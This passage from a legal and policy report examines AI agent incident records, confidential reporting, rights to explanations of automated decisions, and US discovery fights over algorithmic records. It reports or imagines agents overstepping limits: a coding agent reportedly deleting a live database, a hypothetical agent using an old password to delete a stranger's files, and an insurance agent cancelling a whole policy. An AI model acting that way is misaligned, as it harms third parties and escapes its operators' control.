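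The registry's field for which tools an agent could use is blank in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the public sources don't show whether a safeguard worked or failed. Both are basic facts for anyone investigating an agent. The records don't show how much of this information companies withheld for commercial reasons, since journalists may not have asked for it or companies may not have had it.

Kumar and colleagues focus on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Real harm occurred in 81 of these, or 24 percent. That share rises from 8 percent for simple assistants to 54 percent for fully autonomous agents, but regrouping their figures by how each event became public gives a different picture of how dangerous autonomy is.

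| Type of agent | Real harm, all records | Real harm, attacks and accidents in ordinary use | Real harm, researchers' disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Human approves important actions | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Partly autonomous | 40 of 169 | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Most records on assistants come from security researchers, who show that an attack is possible and usually hurt nobody. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is one example. Accidents tend to become public because they did damage, as when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025. When researchers' reports and accidents are considered separately, the gap between assistants and autonomous agents mostly disappears, so the gap mainly reflects who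 publishes what. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm.

Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. Their employer sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if agents look risky. Their paper doesn't push that view, since it warns repeatedly that the registry can't measure how often agents fail. The labels deserve more caution because one person assigned or settled them, and a second reviewer could see that person's answers while checking them. The study therefore has no independent test of how often two people would agree on the labels.

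The twenty cancelled policies would be absent from all three databases unless a customer, a journalist or a court made them public. A low incident count for customer service agents would therefore be very weak evidence of how safe they are.

### Would confidential reports bring in more?

Many people who design reporting systems would reply that companies report honestly only if their reports stay secret. If a company knows that competitors and claimants will read its report, it will write as little as it can, or decide that the event didn't have to be reported. A regulator that promises confidentiality may learn more and prevent more accidents.

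Pustozerova and colleagues found that making reports of attacks on agents too open creates several dangers. An attacker might break into a company's agent partly because the law would then force the company to report its secrets. A competitor might file carefully chosen reports, then compare them with the published totals to work out what a rival had reported. The paper therefore separates the evidence a company should keep from the smaller part it should disclose, and suggests different versions of the disclosure for the public, engineers who need to reproduce the incident, and a court.

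Pustozerova and colleagues use aviation as their model for combining a legal duty to report with confidentiality. The EU has both compulsory and voluntary reporting of aviation incidents, removes names from the reports, and generally avoids punishing people who report honest mistakes. As a warning, they point to the treaty banning biological weapons, where worries about exposing intellectual property have led to under-reporting.

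A company whose own agent is attacked is usually a victim, and has a stronger case for confidentiality than one whose agent harmed a customer. Airlines differ from AI vendors in that, after a plane crash, the passengers' families know which airline was involved and government investigators publish a report. Aviation's confidential reporting system adds information about smaller mistakes without replacing that public inquiry.

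The paper also recommends that standard reports use categories instead of free text, to protect privacy. But in Tesla's robotaxi reports, the categories recorded the speed, the object and the state of the driving system, while only the free text revealed that a person had been driving. A regulator could now add a box for remote operators, but not for causes nobody has thought of yet, and AI agents will probably fail in many new ways.

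Confidentiality makes the most sense for near misses. No one is waiting for an explanation, and a company could easily say nothing, so a regulator needs to offer it something in return for reporting. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports for similar reasons.

The argument that publicity discourages reporting is weaker for injuries, because the law can compel a report. Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Most carmakers have kept filing narratives that anyone can read, so there is little sign that publicity stops companies from reporting under the order. Carmakers might write franker accounts if only NHTSA saw them, but no study has tested this.

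A confidential system might protect future drivers very well, because NHTSA can spot a defect and press for a recall using narratives that the public never sees. But it would not help the motorcyclist's family, who could not connect a report to his death once the names, dates and places had been removed.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to investigate what isn't yet known when a company files its report. It could read a full decision trace in confidence and publish its findings, which would help where a company's own two-hour account lacks detail or is too favourable to the company.

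Even without one, a law could require the deployer to send the injured person a short notice that named the companies involved, listed the records each of them held and told them all to stop deleting those records. The notice would not reveal any system prompt or source code, although some vendors would object to naming their suppliers. In the insurance case, the accident happened eleven days after the cancellation. If the insurer had made the connection at once and had to meet the crash order's five-day deadline, the cyclist could have had his notice by day sixteen, two weeks before the developer was due to delete its copy.

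## Legal rights to an explanation

A notice of that kind would tell the cyclist whom to ask, but it wouldn't entitle him to an answer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people demand an explanation of certain decisions that software makes about them, and since the 1970s US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. European companies have repeatedly claimed trade secrecy to avoid giving explanations, but they have mostly lost.

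### A €10 phone contract

The leading case began in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her unable to afford it.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

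CK won in October 2019. But Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since losing. She sued again, and the second court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included the data used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which other people would get the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

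The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used and how.

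Dun & Bradstreet couldn't meet its duty by sending CK the formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is short and clear enough for an ordinary person to use. The judges also cited official guidelines under which a company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm, so Dun & Bradstreet could meet its duty without publishing the formula.

The judges suggested telling CK how much a change in her data would have affected the result. As a hypothetical example, the company might write that it would have approved her if she had lived at her current address for two more years. The judges added that a company must explain its process even when it is complicated. Because CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", Dun & Bradstreet would have to account for any difference between the real assessment and the favorable one it had sent her.

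### Who gets to see the secret

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if that access would expose a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception, because it requires the interests to be weighed in each case.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must now give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the company's interest against that of the person seeking the explanation. It can release all of the material, part of it, or a version that protects the secret, but it shouldn't leave the person with nothing. The authority's staff have a legal duty of secrecy, so a vendor could show them its system prompt without revealing it to a rival.

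This makes a weak secrecy claim riskier. In the US, the insurance vendor could answer the cyclist's letter by claiming a trade secret, then wait to see whether he sued. In the EU, a company that makes the same claim to someone in CK's position may have to show the material to a regulator, who can check whether the claim is true.

People still have to complain and pursue the complaint, which can take years. The court in Luxembourg ruled in CK's case more than five years after she had won in Austria. She also can't check most explanations herself. The judges didn't adopt the expert's proposal to give her other people's scores for comparison, and where an explanation depends on a secret or on other people's data, she has to trust the authority or court to check it.

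### How regulators and courts have applied the judgment

Twelve days after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that an explanation had to address the individual's case. Companies that claimed secrecy would have to show the authority what they were protecting, and those that failed to explain could face fines.

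The most detailed application so far came from Germany. SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, gave an applicant for a €5,000 loan a score of 85.96 percent. The bank treated that as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no missed payments on file. In November 2025, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA had to say which data it had used, rank the data by influence on the score, and explain how different data would have changed the score. SCHUFA could keep its formulas and comparison groups secret.

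SCHUFA had argued that it would lose an advantage built up over decades if it revealed its weightings. But in April 2025 it had announced a new score that people could calculate for themselves, with twelve factors in place of more than 250 possible ones. The judges saw no convincing reason to keep the workings of the old score secret when the company was about to publish the new one. SCHUFA's plans made its claim look weak, although an old formula can still have some value to a competitor. The court allowed an appeal.

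Some credit agencies have argued that they only supply a score and the bank makes the decision. The Court of Justice largely rejected that defence in a SCHUFA case in December 2023, for scores on which the bank relies heavily. An Austrian agency that denied making automated decisions lost in 2025, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports. A court in Bayreuth went further and presumed that a SCHUFA score had determined the lender's decision unless SCHUFA could show otherwise (PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*). If courts treat AI agents the same way, a vendor whose agent ranks job applicants could itself owe them an explanation, even if the employer sends the rejection.

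In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court ruled in the case of a man who wanted the general economic statistics that a credit bureau had used in his score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that the judges refused to treat these statistics as his personal data, since the same figures could apply to many people. The court left open whether the bureau must disclose them as part of explaining its logic.

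People in the EU can ask for a copy of their personal data whether or not software made a decision about them. If the insurance customer lived there, her messages, the lookup result and the March note about leaving would probably count as personal data. A line in the chain of thought such as "this customer wants to leave" might also count, because the Austrian court accepts that judgements about a person are personal data. A system prompt that is the same for every customer probably isn't personal data, so she could ask the insurer to explain its effect but would have a weaker claim to the text.

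### The Uber and Ola drivers

Two years before CK's judgment, appeal judges in Amsterdam rejected secrecy claims in a dispute involving drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola. The drivers, some of whom had lost their accounts, wanted to know how the companies' software allocated rides, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

The companies replied that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help dishonest drivers avoid detection. The second point was reasonable, because a driver who knows that a 15 percent detour triggers a check can take one of 14 percent. But in three rulings on 4 April 2023, the court mostly sided with the drivers. Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary in Dutch, that the judges found it disproportionate to withhold everything, because disclosing only part of the information would protect the secrets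 well enough. The companies had to disclose the factors they considered and, in broad terms, how much weight each carried.

Uber also said that its staff had reviewed the decisions to dismiss drivers. The court found that this review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. The finding mattered because the judges limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that limit because software can decisively influence a choice that a human formally makes, and notes that Austria's regulator had read the same rule more broadly in 2020.

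In October 2023, after the drivers had won their case, a lower court found that Uber had still not properly explained two dismissals. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The judges accepted Uber's explanation to a third driver (Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*), so the company was evidently able to give an adequate one.

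A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, says in its announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), that no human took part in suspending drivers for suspected fraud or removing those with low ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent removals and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

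The 2026 fine, mainly for letting software decide, was about 1,400 times the 2023 penalty for failing to explain. A company comparing the two has a much stronger reason to add a human reviewer than to write better explanations. If the reviewer does the job properly, drivers gain real protection, but under the Amsterdam rulings they also lose their right to an explanation.

The drivers' data requests have also helped a foundation that is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries over automated pay and ride allocation. Using trip data from such requests, the foundation's economists provisionally estimate that 48 percent of the Dutch drivers in the sample now earn less per hour, according to Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. No court has tested this estimate.

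### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers will both have to keep those logs for at least six months, but the Act doesn't give the people affected a right to read them.

Article 86 of the Act gives them a right to an explanation instead. A person can ask the deployer to explain a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must believe it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article also covers decisions a human makes with an AI system's help, which fills much of the gap Metikoš complained about. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

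Article 78, the confidentiality rule, requires regulators to protect any trade secrets and source code they receive. It doesn't entitle an employer to refuse an explanation. But a regulator who finds in the logs why an applicant was rejected may have to leave out the confidential parts when telling the applicant.

These provisions are of little use to anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the main high-risk rules were due to start (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It postponed the rules in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the logging duties. For listed uses such as hiring, the new date is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A rejected applicant probably can't use Article 86 before then either. Although that article is in a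 different chapter, it depends on a system being classed as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed.

### Reasons for refusing a loan, and scores nobody sees

US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but it gives credit applicants a strong one. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. It can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't score enough points. "Income too low for the amount requested" would be acceptable. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

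Lenders have given these reasons for decades while keeping their scoring formulas secret, which is good evidence that a company can explain a decision without revealing its methods. But the reasons are shallow. An applicant told "too many recent credit applications" doesn't learn how many would have been acceptable, whereas the explanation suggested in CK's case might include that kind of detail.

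A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and others. An employer that plans to reject an applicant because of such a report must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights, so she can dispute any errors.

In January 2026 two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, tried to apply that law to AI by suing Eightfold, which makes hiring software that large employers use. Both have backgrounds in science or technology, and neither got past the automated screening (AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*). They allege that Eightfold secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success" (Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*). They also allege that it labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human had read their applications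 (Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). Their lawyers call the results "hidden credit reports".

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. It argues that it is a software company and that the law doesn't cover software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). That would be a good argument for a program that only sorts CVs for an employer, but it is less convincing if, as the applicants allege, Eightfold compiled data about them from other sources.

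If the applicants win, people in their position could see the report before an employer rejects them, though they might still not learn how Eightfold calculated the score. The employer's copy would be especially useful because the same law lets reporting companies leave "risk scores" and "predictors" out of the file that a person requests from them.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions about jobs, lending, housing, education and healthcare, and businesses already using such systems must comply from January 2027. People will be able to ask how the software processed their information and what it produced. The rules apply only when software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement, and a business can leave trade secrets out of its answer. A separate California rule has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from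 automated hiring decisions for four years. An applicant won't get an explanation from that rule alone, but the records should still exist if she sues.

As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI Act required a company that used AI in an adverse decision about someone's job, loan, insurance or housing to tell that person the main reasons for the decision, how much the system contributed, and the types and sources of data it used. The company could withhold trade secrets, but it had to tell the person that it was doing so and on what basis.

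xAI sued to block the Act, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. In April 2026 they and Colorado's attorney general asked the judge to pause the case, because the legislature might replace or amend the law before it was due to take effect on 30 June. The judge agreed and suspended enforcement until he could rule on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Applicants in Colorado therefore can't rely on the 2024 text, though it is a guide to what a state might demand.

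The EU, Colorado and California differ in who checks a company's claim that information is secret. In the EU, a regulator or court examines the material. Colorado's text would have required the company to say that it was withholding something, which would at least have given a lawyer a basis for further questions. California's exception lets the business make the first decision, and a person who receives an answer with little detail may not be able to tell whether the business withheld a secret.

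### An agent that rejects a job applicant

Suppose a retailer in the EU uses an agent to screen people for warehouse jobs. The agent reads a man's CV, searches the web for his name, finds a news story about a theft by another person with the same name, rates the applicant 2 out of 5 and emails him a rejection.

He can probably get an explanation if no human made the decision. The retailer may say that a recruiter approved it. But if she approved 300 rejections in an hour, she spent an average of twelve seconds on each, and a court that followed the Amsterdam rulings could well call her review symbolic.

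The retailer would then have to tell him which personal data the agent used, including the news story. He would see the mistake at once, without needing the system prompt, the chain of thought or an expert in neural networks. So the GDPR can remove commercial secrecy in a case like this without revealing much that a competitor would want.

A bad judgement would be harder to explain than a factual error. If the agent read his CV correctly and still rated him 2, the retailer may not know why. It could rerun the application with one detail changed at a time and tell him which change made the difference, which is roughly what the judges suggested for CK. It could also easily have a language model write a plausible paragraph about "limited relevant experience". He couldn't tell a real explanation from an invented one, but a regulator with the decision trace and permission to run the agent might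 be able to.

If the retailer's vendor never saved the search result, the retailer would breach its duty, but he still wouldn't learn about the thief.

### An agent that deletes a stranger's files

Suppose a software company tells its agent to free up storage. The agent finds an old password, logs in to a small backup service and deletes a folder. The folder holds the family photographs and tax records of a woman who has never heard of the software company.

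Her loss may be worse than his, but she is much less likely to get an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union described the right as one to learn how a company used someone's personal data to obtain a result, such as a credit profile. The agent didn't assess her, and it may have chosen the folder by its size without opening any files. Her lawyer could argue that deleting her records was an automated decision that seriously affected her, but the argument would be strained.

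She has a better claim to be told that something happened. Under the GDPR, the accidental or unlawful destruction of personal data can be a data breach, and the backup service may have to notify her if the risk to her is high. The notice has to describe the breach and its likely consequences. It doesn't have to explain why an agent destroyed the data, and the backup service may not know that an agent was involved.

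| Right | Rejected applicant | Woman whose files the agent deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR explanation | Yes, unless a human really decided | Probably not |
| GDPR breach notice | No | Possibly, but without the agent's reasons |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably from December 2027 | No, because clearing storage isn't a listed high-risk use |
| US reasons for refusing credit | No | No |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Only if courts treat the agent's rating as a consumer report | No |
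| California's automated decision rules | Yes, from January 2027, minus trade secrets | No |

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for banks, employers and other institutions that judge people. The Court of Justice said the main purpose of CK's right was to let her contest the decision. That makes sense for a refused contract, which the operator can still grant. The woman has nothing to contest, since no appeal will bring her photographs back. She needs evidence of who was at fault.

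Lawmakers could extend the right to an explanation to anyone an agent seriously harms. They would have to decide how serious the harm must be, because an agent can take thousands of actions a day and a company can't explain each one to everyone it might have affected. They would also have to decide who must provide the explanation, which is easy for a bank but much harder when a vendor, a developer and a deployer each hold part of the record.

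The insurance customer would have a stronger claim to an explanation than the woman with the photographs. If she lived in the EU, she could argue that cancelling her policy was an automated decision with a legal effect on her. The insurer might call the cancellation a malfunction, but it still ended her cover. The cyclist could not make this argument, because the agent never handled any information about him.

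## How lawsuits obtain the records

The cyclist has no right to an explanation, so he will probably have to sue to see the vendor's logs. A US court can order companies to hand over records, even records that are trade secrets. But he must first state in writing what the companies did wrong, which he would need the logs to find out.

### Pleading before seeing the records

In US federal courts, the complaint that begins a lawsuit must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. If it doesn't, the judge can dismiss the case before discovery, when each side must give the other relevant records. The rule protects companies from having to hand over records to anyone with a grievance.

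The cyclist can allege that the customer asked to remove one car and that the agent cancelled her whole policy, because both facts are in her chat. He would probably also have to allege that the vendor was careless, perhaps by leaving out a confirmation check or ignoring earlier complaints. Judges allow some informed guessing when the other side holds the facts, but he has little to base a guess on. He would also have to persuade the judge that a software vendor owes anything to a stranger who lost a source of compensation, and the logs would not help him with that.

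Other claimants have based their complaints on what they could see from outside. Suzanne Adams' estate used videos her son had posted. In Idaho, disabled adults whose Medicaid support budgets had suddenly fallen couldn't say what was wrong with the state's formula, so they made its secrecy part of their case. Courthouse News reports that they cited a Medicaid Act rule requiring the state to make its budget method "open to public inspection".

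In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in 2023, patients allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to refuse to pay for their care after they left hospital. They couldn't see how the program worked, but they had their policy documents, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge dismissed several of their claims and let those based on that promise continue.

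Derek Mobley is suing Workday for discrimination. Many employers use the company's software to screen job applicants. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read his application.

Filing a complaint costs a few hundred dollars in court fees, but the lawyer's time costs far more. A lawyer who gets paid only if the client wins may not spend weeks investigating a claim that a judge could dismiss.

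### What a judge will order

A claimant who gets past that stage can ask for records that are relevant to the claim and not privileged. The request must be proportionate to the case, given the money at stake, each side's resources and who already has the information. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, applies this test to *Lokken*. The patients first had to show why the records mattered, a requirement meant to prevent "fishing expeditions". UnitedHealth then had to show that a request was irrelevant or too burdensome.

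UnitedHealth had already tried to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The judge refused in September 2025, partly because splitting discovery would cause unnecessary delay, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Six months later, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on what the company had to produce.

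| What the patients wanted | Ruling |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, what it was for, and whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Granted, with the names of the people who developed it |
| The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it | Refused as irrelevant to the contract claims |
| Policies and staff training for claims from nursing facilities | Granted from January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict |
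| The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict | Granted, with the members' names |
| Investigations | Granted for government inquiries into AI and nH Predict in this kind of care; refused for internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| UnitedHealth's overall value, revenue and profits | Refused, though it must produce the savings it projected on this care |

Elkins granted the request for the older records partly because a US Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's refusals of this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the program. Without that public report, the patients would have had a weaker case for getting them.

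The judge refused the patients the source code because they could prove their surviving claim without it, not because it was secret. They claim that a program, nH Predict, made decisions UnitedHealth had promised to leave to doctors. That claim got them past the pleading stage, but it also limited the records they could see. They may prove that UnitedHealth relied on nH Predict without learning whether its predictions were accurate. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the program to decide coverage.

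The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2026 the court gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents, with the patients' agreement, and reset the deadlines for discovery and expert evidence. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

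### When another company has the records

Teachers in Houston sued their school district in 2014 over performance scores that put their jobs at risk. The software company SAS calculated the scores by comparing the progress of each teacher's pupils with the state average. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the district refused to produce the method because it was SAS's trade secret and the district didn't have it. The district had never checked the scores or paid anyone else to check them.

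If the cyclist sued only the insurer, he could get the same answer about the vendor's code and the developer's chain of thought. He could subpoena those companies for the records, but courts protect outsiders from such demands more than they protect the parties to a lawsuit. He could instead sue all three companies, but he would then face three sets of lawyers.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday's customers have important evidence because they are the employers and know whom they hired. Workday gave Mobley's lawyers a list of its customers in October 2025, but by January the lawyers hadn't subpoenaed any of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). The lawyers had apparently left whole batches of Workday's documents unopened for months. They had also asked the court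 to order the release of bias tests, then failed to file the further arguments a magistrate judge requested.

Judge Rita Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The case could cover hundreds of millions of job applications or applicants, and she asked whether the lawyers would invest the resources it required or bring in another firm. Workday also hadn't finished producing its records, and the claimants were still waiting for its bias audits. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some California claims survived a challenge in June 2026, and in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling on age discrimination.

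### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Electrek (2025) reports that within about three minutes, the car had combined its video and sensor data into one file, sent it to Tesla and marked its own copy for deletion. When the claimants asked for the file, Tesla said it didn't exist.

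Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes how the claimants found the data. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a drive of downloaded data that he said was corrupted. By 2024, after years of requests to Tesla, the claimants' lawyers were preparing for trial without the file. As a last attempt, they recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them.

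Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The claimants' adviser, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected because starting it could trigger a software update and destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work from a copy. In October 2024, he found the key data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the file five and a half years earlier.

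Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Beth Bloom didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the file on purpose, but she made the company pay the claimants' costs of retrieving the data.

Both sides thought the recovered video helped them. It showed that the car detected a pedestrian from about 116 feet away, a distance it would cover in roughly 1.3 seconds at 62 miles an hour. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the claimants argued that the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending.

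In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. The company had declined to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The case was pending in a federal appeals court in July, when a business group filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

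Tesla's proprietary data format was also a technical obstacle, though mostly for outsiders, since Tesla designed the format and could read it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, calls data in this format "super painful" to extract.

The claimants could check Tesla's answer because they had the computer from the car. The cyclist has no such device to examine, because every record of the agent's run is on a company's servers. Even for Teslas, this kind of check may no longer be possible. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

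### Making sense of the records

A company that agrees to release confidential records will usually want the other side to keep them secret. In Idaho, Ritchie Eppink, a lawyer for disability claimants, asked the state how it turned an assessment of someone's needs into a budget, and the state replied that this was a trade secret. Associated Press (2016) reports that the state later offered to show the claimants the budget information if they promised to keep it confidential. The claimants refused and sued. A promise of secrecy might have let them check their own budgets, but it could have stopped them from helping the roughly 3,600 people in the programme.

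The plaintiffs got a court order within weeks. Ritchie Eppink told the US Senate that the trade secret turned out to be formulas in the hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023).

Understanding the spreadsheet took much longer. The claimants hired three experts for more than $40,000, and their legal team worked over 2,000 hours before the settlement. The state started with the records of 3,512 people but used only 733 of them to build its formulas, because so many of the rest were wrong or incomplete. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) also reports that staff increased 62 percent of the disputed budgets they reviewed by hand. Nobody at the agency could explain why particular budgets had fallen, and each witness named a colleague who might know.

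The judge ruled that the system violated the claimants' constitutional right to due process, which here meant a fair chance to challenge the cuts. He ordered the state to pay $400,234 for four years of work by the claimants' lawyers. Federal civil rights law allows such awards, but in an ordinary US injury case even the winner usually pays its own lawyers.

The Houston teachers' expert saw much more of SAS's code than any teacher could, but he still couldn't reproduce the scores. Each score also depended on other teachers' results, so one mistake could affect the whole district. Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' due process claim continue, holding that a public body which can't explain a secret score should stop using it for decisions as serious as dismissal. He didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets. The district settled and agreed to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The American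 Federation of Teachers said that no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The teachers therefore won without learning whether their scores were right. That is enough for a claimant who wants to stop a decision, but it wouldn't get the cyclist's medical bills paid. The judges in Houston and Idaho also relied on constitutional rights against public bodies, which the cyclist couldn't use against a private insurer.

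Idaho had promised to replace its system, but the publisher of the assessment it chose refused to let claimants see the user's manual, even though it sold the manual on its website for $130. The judge ruled in 2023 that people needed access. He said the state could also choose a tool without such secrecy, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023).

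The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) held the state in contempt for missing its June 2022 deadline. The judge faulted the state for delaying the new system without asking him, but not for choosing the publisher's assessment, because nobody had foreseen the dispute. In September 2025, thirteen years after the first lawsuit, Idaho was still choosing a replacement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

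### Twenty million chats

In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, far more than any of these claimants obtained. The newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted to study how ChatGPT produces text that they say copies their work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judge rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs for conversations that involved the newspapers. The 20 million conversations are a random sample from two years of use, so the newspapers' experts can use them to estimate how often something happens. With OpenAI's search, they would have had to trust the company to find everything relevant. Relying on OpenAI's selection can be risky, as METR found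 with the transcripts the company first selected for it.

In March 2026 the judge also ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal, and put off deciding whether to penalise the company, Bloomberg Law reports.

The sample excluded conversations from business accounts and from customers who use OpenAI's models through its API, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). An insurer's chat agent would normally run through the API, so even this large sample left out the kind of records the cyclist needs.

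### What one claim can pay for

The newspapers could afford to fight over the same logs three times and then pay people to analyse them. An individual has the same formal right to discovery, but a judge applying the proportionality test considers how much money is at stake, and so could reasonably grant the newspapers 20 million logs and refuse the cyclist a thousand.

In the earlier invented example, each claim was worth $2 million, and the log raised the chance of winning from 10 to 40 percent. A lawyer who takes a third of any award could expect about $67,000 from the cyclist's case without the log and $267,000 with it. Even the larger sum is less than the roughly $440,000 that Idaho's claimants spent on lawyers and experts in a dispute about a spreadsheet. If all twenty people with similar claims sued together, their lawyer could expect about $5.3 million with the log, enough to pay for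 a serious investigation, but the cyclist doesn't know about the other nineteen.

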